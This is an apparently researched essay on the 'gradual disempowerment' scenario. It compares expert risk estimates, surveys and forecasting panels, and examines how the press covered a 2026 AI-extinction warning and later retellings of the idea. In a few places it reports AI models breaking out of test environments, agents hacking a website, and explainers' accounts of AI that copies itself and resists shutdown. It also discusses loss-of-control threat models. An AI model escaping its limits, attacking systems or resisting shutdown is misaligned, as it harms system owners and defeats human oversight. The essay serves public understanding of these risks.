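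Time spans matter nearly as much. Hubinger's figure looks far more optimistic than Duvenaud's partly because it covers only ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. Hubinger didn't say it would stay constant, and he may think most of the danger comes early.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", and LeCun has said much the same. The numbers are still a useful sign of how worried each person is, but not of how worried they are about gradual disempowerment.

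### Davidson's comparison

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guessed that one version of the gradual scenario, in which technical alignment is solved but all humans are still disempowered, is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

His guess leaves out every case in which a few owners or officials keep their power, even if markets slowly take it from everyone else. It also leaves out AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in these two cases could accept his guess and still be very worried.

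His figure is also a ratio, not a probability. It implies a 2% chance if the other dangers in his comparison are 20% likely, and 5% if they are 50% likely. Davidson called the post "very rough" and had spent only a couple of days on the subject.

### What the surveys asked

The largest survey to estimate the danger dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those it contacted, and published the results in January 2024. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argued that the framing of the question inflated the danger.

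The wording of the question affected the answers. AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions, and the share who put the chance at 10% or higher ranged from 38% to 51%, as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported. The median was 5% when the question allowed any cause and 10% when it specified that people had been unable to control AI. These medians are inconsistent as forecasts, because a catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause.

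The question is also hard to apply to the gradual scenario, because it combined disempowerment with extinction. A respondent who expected people to grow rich but lose their influence might not have considered that outcome "similarly severe". Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on how labour markets or governments would respond to it.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. It found little concern about existential threats, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. Someone who answered "job losses" would have named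 a step in the argument for gradual takeover without mentioning an existential threat.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security specialists the survey question that comes closest to describing a gradual AI takeover. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, they sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April and July 2026. They asked respondents to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security. "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" made the top three for 39%, the same share as security flaws in AI systems, compared with 72% for deliberate misuse and 51% for automated disinformation.

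Many of these specialists therefore take the idea seriously, but a ranking doesn't show how likely they think it is. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet most respondents put the chance that AI would drive humanity to extinction within 50 years below 1%. Either they thought people could usually survive a loss of control, or they had something much smaller in mind, such as one program that escapes its operators. If they meant the second, it may already have happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through their limits and acted against real computer systems.

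The respondents probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do. The researchers found them through professional networks and personal recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

### Panels that rated many risks

A larger international panel rated a risk that closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds, starting in September 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's reasons and could change their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines this as delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control,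 in ways that may leave people disempowered.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming nobody took new precautions and once assuming governments and companies took cost-effective ones. With precautions, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. Loss of human agency was not one of those five, so its average was between 5% and 10%.

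The study's bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, so this result is less alarming than it sounds for a five-year period. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion (about 0.3% of what the US economy produces in a year), or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something like democracy or privacy. A costly failure caused by careless delegation could therefore count even if people remained fully in charge afterwards.

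The panel was more worried about power concentration, which it gave an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and 11% with them. For competition between AI developers or countries, the figures were 17% and 7%. The experts apparently thought governments could slow a race more easily than they could spread out power once a few companies had it. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%.

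Saeri and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic attack may be easier to picture than a slow but catastrophic social change. If so, their method could understate the gradual risk compared with other risks.

A third panel estimated the chance of a much more severe AI catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%, far below those in Saeri and colleagues' study. The gap is unsurprising, since a large financial loss could count as a catastrophe in that study, while this panel's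 definition requires over 800 million deaths.

A loss of control that left people comfortable would not show up in a count of deaths, and even a fatal one might happen too slowly to meet a five-year limit. The same panel's forecast about democracy is more relevant. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That fits the argument that AI could free governments from depending on their citizens, but it fits power concentration just as well.

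The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* also found that experts were worried about particular steps in the gradual argument. Their main concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. A person could fear all three without expecting them to combine into a permanent loss of human control.

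### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, gave no overall probability. It concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted, but that AI was improving in relevant abilities such as working without supervision. The incidents that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe happened later. They don't show that AI could defeat humanity, but they make the February assessment less reassuring.

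The report treats the loss of human autonomy as a separate risk. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its output too readily, and that a small share of companion app users become lonelier or less sociable. Both findings are about individuals, so neither directly addresses the gradual scenario, which concerns whole societies.

### Why informed people reach different totals

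Two people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree widely about how likely gradual disempowerment is. This illustration uses invented numbers, and each one is the chance that a step happens if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most work better or more cheaply than people | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The economy, the state and culture come to run without needing people | 0.4 | 0.8 |
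| People fail to keep their influence through ownership, votes or AI that represents them | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| They never win it back | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four steps happen | 0.09 | 0.29 |

They agree about AI's abilities and about the chance of recovery, but one total is more than three times the other. Someone who thinks institutions change slowly would choose a lower number for the second step. Someone who accepts Davidson's argument about capital, or Greenblatt's about AI advisers, would choose a lower number for the third.

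The method's weaknesses can push the answer up or down. Someone who expected the losses to reinforce one another might raise the last number from 0.5 to 0.9, which would bring the higher total to 52%. Dividing the argument into more steps tends to lower the answer. If someone replaced the 0.8 in the third step with separate chances of 0.8 that ownership, voting and AI representatives would each fail, the product would be only 0.51. Multiplying the three chances would be a mistake if the same cause, such as a government that had stopped obeying the law, would make all three fail together.

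Better estimates would need questions whose answers somebody could eventually check. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". The index is difficult to design because people disagree about what it means for a whole population to get what it wants. Duvenaud was also helping to train an AI model on text written before 1930. If that model could predict newspaper headlines from 1940, forecasters would have more reason to trust a current model that used the same method to predict headlines from 2035.

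### Whether slow institutions would delay it

Some researchers who expect AI to be very powerful still doubt that society will change quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology advances. In November 2026, they announced a new research organisation to study those limits.

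Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. Many AI executives talk as if superintelligence would sweep such obstacles away, and Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's harshest critics share this assumption. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. They would instead work out which obstacles are worth removing, such as slow drug testing.

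The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and expected the full economic and social transformation to take decades. They also predicted that people and organisations would stay mostly in control, and that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. They called this their median expectation and gave no probabilities.

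In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies. In their 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues keep the argument about slow adoption but say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", including in governments. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as the models improve.

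Slow adoption would make sudden upheaval less likely, but gradual disempowerment could still happen, since people could lose their influence over 40 years as well as over ten. The prediction about human work challenges the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more directly. If companies needed millions of people to supervise AI, those people could still strike, resign or refuse instructions. The strength of this challenge depends on whether the supervisors would have real work to do or would end up like the furniture maker's directors, who approved plans they no longer read.

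Duvenaud replies, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that competition would force the change through. Established companies may take decades to reorganise, but new companies can build themselves around AI from the start. If such companies had 5% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales rose by 10% a year, they would have half of the market after 31 years. At 30% a year, they would need 11 years, even if none of the older companies ever changed.

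This works only where newcomers can enter the market and customers can switch. A new hospital needs a licence, and a court has no competitors. Some work also can't be sped up, such as a trial that measures a drug's effects over five years. Competition could therefore transform software and online retail long before it transformed medicine or government. People would then keep some influence over the state while losing it in parts of the economy, which would give them time to respond.

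Some of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues want to remove may also protect people's influence. For example, they criticise bans on AI legal advice for hindering useful technology. These bans make advice more expensive, but they also mean that the legal system still needs lawyers. Lifting them would help clients now but remove one reason that institutions depend on people.

The two sides expect different outcomes in markets that are open to newcomers. Kapoor and colleagues would have strong support for their view of the pace of change if companies with many human employees kept their customers for years after AI could do the same work more cheaply. Duvenaud would have the better case if companies with almost no staff quickly took those customers.

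## How the news reported the extinction warnings of September 2026

Estimates like Hubinger's reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026. That evening the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had quit Anthropic because he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control and destroy humanity. According to The Daily Wire, Coxon gave his reasons on X within 20 minutes. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training new models. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

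People who still worked at Anthropic then backed him. Hubinger agreed and gave his estimate of over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on how people can supervise very capable AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence built by self-improving AI systems. Axios left this out when it quoted him, but it told readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

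Headlines over the next two days were mostly about extinction. Axios ran "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", and TechSpot ran *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Coxon gave interviews to Fox News and CNN, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

Politicians responded almost as quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) described the reaction as bipartisan in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Politicians from both parties did respond, but only three of the 22 governors and members of Congress who called for AI regulation in response were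 Republicans, according to a count cited by The Daily Wire.

The clearest official rejection came from Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, who told a conference in Washington on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in this kind of "doom loop". He said markets, industry cooperation and contact with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not neutral. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a more independent critic, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

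### How the outlets treated the warning

The Associated Press's coverage was restrained. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, began with Coxon's complaint that the companies were not acting responsibly. She wrote that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, which is milder than Coxon's claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. She also reminded readers that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments that summer.

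Axios was more alarmed. It said its journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside the AI companies for months, that these people sounded increasingly frightened, and that it seemed reckless not to take them seriously. In the same article, it called the warnings vague and impossible to validate. Both judgments were fair. The insiders had seen models that the public had not, so their fear was worth reporting, but readers couldn't check what it was based on.

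Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained why the numbers sounded so different outside the industry. A researcher who says 10% may mainly mean that nobody knows much about an unprecedented technology, but most other people hear a safety warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

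The comparison captures how the number sounds, but it could mislead readers about how Hubinger arrived at it. An engineer can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of past flights, while Hubinger's figure is a judgement about something that has never happened. That doesn't make the figure reassuring, since few passengers would board a plane if Boeing said it had no idea whether it would stay in the air.

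In the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) asked what anyone was supposed to do about Coxon's warning. She complained that he had named no project to shut down, shared no emails or screenshots, and suggested no legislation. Without these, she thought, he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz made a similar complaint, accusing him of "vagueposting". Forlini still credited Coxon with giving other researchers an opening to speak.

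The complaint about proposals is a little unfair, since Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban and told Fox News that countries would have to cooperate. The demand for evidence is more reasonable for some of his claims than for others. He said the companies were behaving irresponsibly, and internal emails could help prove or disprove that. He also said people in the industry privately feared extinction, and his colleagues partly confirmed this by agreeing in public. But no screenshot could settle whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, because that is a forecast about systems nobody has built.

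### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as mid-October, at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. OpenAI was also planning a stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had told journalists it began training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than any it had released. Critics therefore suspected that the companies were exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, or to bring about regulations that would keep smaller competitors out.

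The Daily Wire made this charge most forcefully, calling the episode "an op". It pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months, which the Wall Street Journal didn't mention until the tenth paragraph of its article. It also reported that staff at three AI policy groups had shared his post within 15 minutes, and that all three groups had funding ties to Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

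The point about Coxon's short time at the company is fair, because readers could easily have taken him for a long-serving insider. The rest is weak evidence of a plot. People who campaign for limits on AI would probably share such a post quickly even if nobody had asked them to, and a shared donor doesn't show that Anthropic was involved. Fox News asked Coxon whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone, and he said no.

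Coxon also had less to gain than the charge suggests. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). The Daily Wire replied that he might still own shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, and the ban he suggested would have hurt both companies. Even Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which mocked him in its headline, reported that he didn't stand to profit if Anthropic's valuation rose.

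If Anthropic had planned the episode as advertising, it took a large risk. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded by demanding a delay to the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The company might still benefit from a warning it hadn't planned, and its employees might be both sincere and self-interested. But their motives don't determine whether the warning is correct, and The Daily Wire itself said the concerns deserved to be taken seriously even if people were raising them for bad reasons.

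### Why this warning spread

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg compared how many views their posts received on X.

| Researcher | Left | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

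Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's, though Lichtenberg measured them over different periods. Reports that Coxon's post had reached 100 million people treated views as people, although someone who sees a post several times can add several views. Sharma had studied how Claude might distort users' beliefs and choices, so the author whose research was closest to the gradual scenario received the least attention.

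Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, ChatGPT was a few months old and hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. By September 2026 many Americans already distrusted the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 64% did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about rising electricity prices. Forlini adds that the public had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, which gave people a real example of AI acting against its makers' wishes.

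Neither explanation requires Coxon to have made a better argument than Leike or Sharma. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Someone who can't judge whether AI might cause extinction sees that thousands of people have shared the warning, assumes they know something, and shares it too. The next person sees that even more people have shared it, although nobody has added any evidence. Something as minor as which accounts shared a post first can start the process.

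A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is a poor guide to whether the warning is right. Suppose a reader thinks the warning has a 10% chance of being right. If false warnings go viral as often as true ones, 100 million views should leave her estimate at 10%. If true warnings go viral twice as often, her estimate should rise to about 18%. Public agreement among people like Hubinger is better evidence, because they know the technology. But they share an employer and much of the same information, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than three independent judgements.

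### Which catastrophes the explainers described

Articles on how AI could kill people described weapons and rogue systems. Axios' guide to p(doom) described two broad paths: people could use powerful AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or lose control of AI that copies itself, resists shutdown and attacks infrastructure. It also described AI that builds better versions of itself before people can understand them. Axios' article on the extinction debate listed nearly the same dangers.

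The p(doom) guide mentioned gradual disempowerment only in its definitions of "doom" and didn't explain how people could lose control of society without an attack. Elsewhere, it used "losing control" to mean AI escaping its operators.

The coverage included parts of the gradual argument without connecting them. Coxon and Marks both described companies that kept building something they feared because their rivals would build it anyway. The imaginary furniture maker faces similar pressure, but the coverage described it only among companies that develop AI, not among the businesses and governments that use it. The coverage also mentioned job losses, but as a separate reason for Americans to dislike AI.

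The Daily Wire came closest to discussing the economic version when it dismissed the idea that billionaires would let AI take every job. It argued that if everyone were unemployed, money would have no meaning and billionaires would have nobody left to buy from. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI-run businesses could go on trading with one another, and they don't assume that any billionaire would want the result.

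### Research on the content and effects of AI risk stories

A few prominent articles can't show how often the rest of the press mentioned a gradual loss of control. Measuring that would take a content analysis, in which researchers count the topics and sources in a large sample of stories. The best-known content analyses of AI coverage are old. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), studied six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, announcements or initiatives. Chuan, Tsai and Cho, in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), found that journalists mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks. Extinction warnings have since become far more prominent, but the September stories still relied heavily on people from the industry.

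Critics often say that stories about AI causing extinction distract people from harms it is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

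Hoes was not trying to defend the extinction warnings. She described them as "sci-fi doom", which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the result, objected to. The experiments were also large, averaging 3,600 people each, so they would probably have detected a substantial distraction effect. But reading a few headlines once is very different from living through weeks of coverage like that of September 2026.

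Extinction stories might still distract institutions, even if they don't distract individual readers, because politicians' time and newspapers' space are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim of political distraction largely unsupported, since attention to AI's immediate problems had not fallen and had in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction. But attention to both could have grown because AI was becoming a bigger subject, so present harms might still have received more attention without the extinction debate.

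Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They found that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, respondents supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but the messages failed to make a plausible case for worrying.

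These findings suggest that campaigners could explain the beginning of the gradual scenario more easily than extinction, because it starts with work and companionship. The end may be harder to explain, because losing influence over institutions is even more abstract than death.

### What Americans told pollsters

Many Americans feared AI before Coxon resigned. Android Central reported on an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most respondents said AI was likely to destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth held both views. The views are compatible, but the overlap suggests that many people had not thought much about how AI would destroy humanity.

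Later polls used different questions:

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% of voters said it was |
| Politico | 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

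The rising numbers don't show that the September warnings changed people's minds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could call it unlikely in the first poll, a moderate risk in the second and a concern in the third without changing her view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated one question from March, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm, little changed from before. That question is about daily life, not survival, but the answers give no sign of a general change in opinion.

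Headlines also made the Politico result sound more dramatic than it was. The majority in Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), included everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 26% called the risk moderate, 20% significant and 17% "almost certain". That 17% was far more pessimistic than most of the experts in the news. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who issued such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

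Support for stopping AI depended on the options each poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) similarly reported that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in late September thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

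Before the September warnings, voters' concern about AI had not made it an important political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that only 6% of voters in The Argument's June poll named AI among their top two issues. In early October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Those voters may still choose candidates for other reasons.

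The pollsters left out the gradual scenario, much as the explainers had. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. Neither answer covered the fear of losing influence to AI that did its job well. Labow's poll came closer to covering this fear. About eight in ten adults in that poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

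## How the gradual scenario reached the news and changed in the retelling

The reporters and pollsters who left out the gradual scenario in September 2026 could have found it in the previous year's news. Axios quoted Christiano that month, who in 2019 had described a slow loss of control. But his remark to Axios was about people losing control of superintelligence they had failed to align, after which "most people could die".

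*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments and businesses treat people fairly well because they need them, and would have less reason to once AI did the work. This is the claim most worth following through the coverage, because it separates the paper from older worries about automation and a short article can easily leave it out.

### The first reports in 2025

The Decoder, a website that covers AI, preserved the claim in its article *Study warns: creeping AI development could lead to our 'gradual disempowerment'*. The article covered both explicit and implicit influence, traced them through the economy, culture and the state, and distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment.

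The Decoder made one important change, writing that "even small improvements in AI capabilities" can undermine human influence. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about incremental improvements. They think many of these could add up to AI that outcompetes people at almost everything, which a single small improvement wouldn't do. The Decoder also called the paper a "study" and quoted only its authors. Readers could have taken it for a set of measurements, when it is an argument with several disputed steps.

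Duvenaud presented the idea to a general audience in a Guardian opinion piece headlined "Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant". According to *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary by his institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, he described changes that readers might notice themselves. Friends would lose jobs and struggle to find others. Companies would stop hiring because they expected better AI next year, and people who kept their jobs would spend more of the day accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. His four remedies, which include better ways for people to organise and defend their interests, closely follow those in the paper.

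The institute called this danger "more immediate" than a rogue takeover, although the paper gives no timetable. Others also made the forecast sound more certain. On 14 September 2026, in *Must-Read*, the speaker Gerd Leonhard (2026) recommended a post about the paper and told his readers that it explained how too much AI "will lead to humanity's demise". Kulveit and colleagues had written that disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to extinction.

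### The CBS report

The scenario reached a major American broadcaster on 19 October, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (Raviv, 2026). According to its summary, researchers thought the time to prepare was now, and one of them called the scenario "a civilization-scale problem". One interviewee, Jay Chooi, runs Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace. He put gradual disempowerment at "the very top of my list" and thought many people felt powerless because solving it would take a society-wide effort.

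The headline has some basis in the paper. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that it is particularly hard to resist because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. But calling it "hardest" ranks it above every other AI danger, which is much more open to dispute. Davidson, for example, thinks a gradual loss would be easier to stop than a sudden one because people would have time to respond.

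Raviv introduced the subject through what AI does for an individual user, beginning with digital assistants and naming Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. This suits a general audience, because far more people have used an assistant than have thought about how a government's revenue affects its behaviour. The video CBS News originally attached to the article covered the better-known danger, with a safety advocate calling for serious oversight if AI threatened humanity with extinction.

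Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned that researchers disagree. 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the problem, acknowledges in its introduction that people disagree about how serious it is. CBS had aired a doubter's view of the extinction warnings a few weeks earlier. In *AI risks* (2026), the correspondent David Pogue interviewed three people about AI going rogue, including Hinton, and asked Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme, whether to take such warnings seriously. For the gradual scenario, Davidson or Greenblatt would be a more useful doubter than someone who thinks AI is overrated, because both expect extremely capable AI and still doubt that everyone would lose control.

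### From institutions to individuals

The next day, Futurism turned the story into one about people who stop thinking. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) wrote that some of the experts who spoke to CBS feared people would end up waiting for a bot to decide for them. He quoted Chooi's interview and Kulveit's point that nobody has to plan the process. The headline's phrase "empty vessels" does not appear in those quotations.

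Landymore's first examples were people mocked as "meat proxies" because they ask AI to do and plan everything, and hikers who got stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. He then mentioned that cheaper AI might put companies with human workers out of business, but called this "a more extreme imagining" of the scenario. In the paper, that competition is the main cause. Landymore kept the scenario's name and, like the paper, described no AI plot, but his headline put AI in control of people, which suggests the kind of takeover that Kulveit was ruling out.

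By 23 October the story had reached Natural News, a website known for conspiracy theories and false health claims. Its article, *Researchers: AI tools could lead to "gradual disempowerment" of humanity* (2026), was labelled "cognitive collapse" and described a future in which people "surrender decision-making, critical thinking and physical labor to AI systems". It was closer to the paper than Futurism's article on one point, because it named employers' economic incentives as the cause. But "surrender" makes the loss sound like a choice, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who refuse.

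The shift towards individuals began before journalists took it up. *Who's in Charge?*, which two of the paper's authors helped to write, had already applied the word "disempowerment" to single conversations with a chatbot. *Gradual disempowerment is already happening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied Kulveit's research to a personal decline in creativity and critical thinking, and its writer complained that ordinary people had no way to assess themselves.

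*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a better case for the individual version. A paper map takes over only navigation, and someone who relies on a bad one ends up in the wrong town and learns from it. A general assistant can take over deciding what to do, and it rarely fails badly enough for its user to learn from the mistake. The writer admits that leaving small decisions to AI may free people to think harder about large ones.

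But a person can keep her judgement and still lose her influence. If a bookkeeper never uses AI and reads every contract to the end, her employer can still replace her with it, and her government can still come to rely on taxing data centres instead of workers. A train driver who asks a chatbot what to think about everything still has influence while no machine can do his job, because he and his colleagues can bring the city to a halt by striking. Kulveit and colleagues would worry more about the bookkeeper, although the driver better fits the danger described in the Futurism version.

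The two problems are connected, since people who let AI do their thinking may be slower to object when institutions stop needing them. But the difference between them matters most in deciding what to do. If the problem is lazy thinking, the bookkeeper has already solved it for herself, and a newspaper can end the story by advising readers to copy her. Her good habits won't save her job or make her vote count for more if the problem is that institutions no longer depend on people.

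### Why a slow loss is hard to report

The extinction warnings of September involved a named researcher, a resignation and a public post, while the gradual scenario has no event, villain or date. In a well-known 1965 paper on foreign news, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that events are more likely to become news if they fit the time between one edition and the next. Their example was a dam, which gets little attention while workers build it and plenty on the day it opens. They also thought stories about identifiable people were more likely to be reported.

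A fall in the labour share from 60% to 30% over 40 years would transform the economy, but it would average less than 0.2 percentage points a quarter. Ordinary quarterly changes are often larger than that, so no single release of the figures would justify a headline.

Decisions can be just as hard to cover. Suppose a city council argues about its budget for three weeks in 2026, and ten years later approves an AI system's draft in four minutes. A reporter at the later meeting would see councillors vote as the law requires. The story is the change since 2026, and somebody would have to remember the earlier meeting or look it up to notice it. Many of the local newspapers that used to do this work have closed.

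Each retelling illustrated the gradual scenario with something easier to picture. CBS used the launch of new assistants, Futurism used the stranded hikers, and Natural News apparently used an angry machine. Product launches are at least part of how a gradual takeover would happen. The hikers are a weaker example, because advice that strands someone on a mountain is an obvious failure, while the gradual scenario would mostly involve advice that worked.

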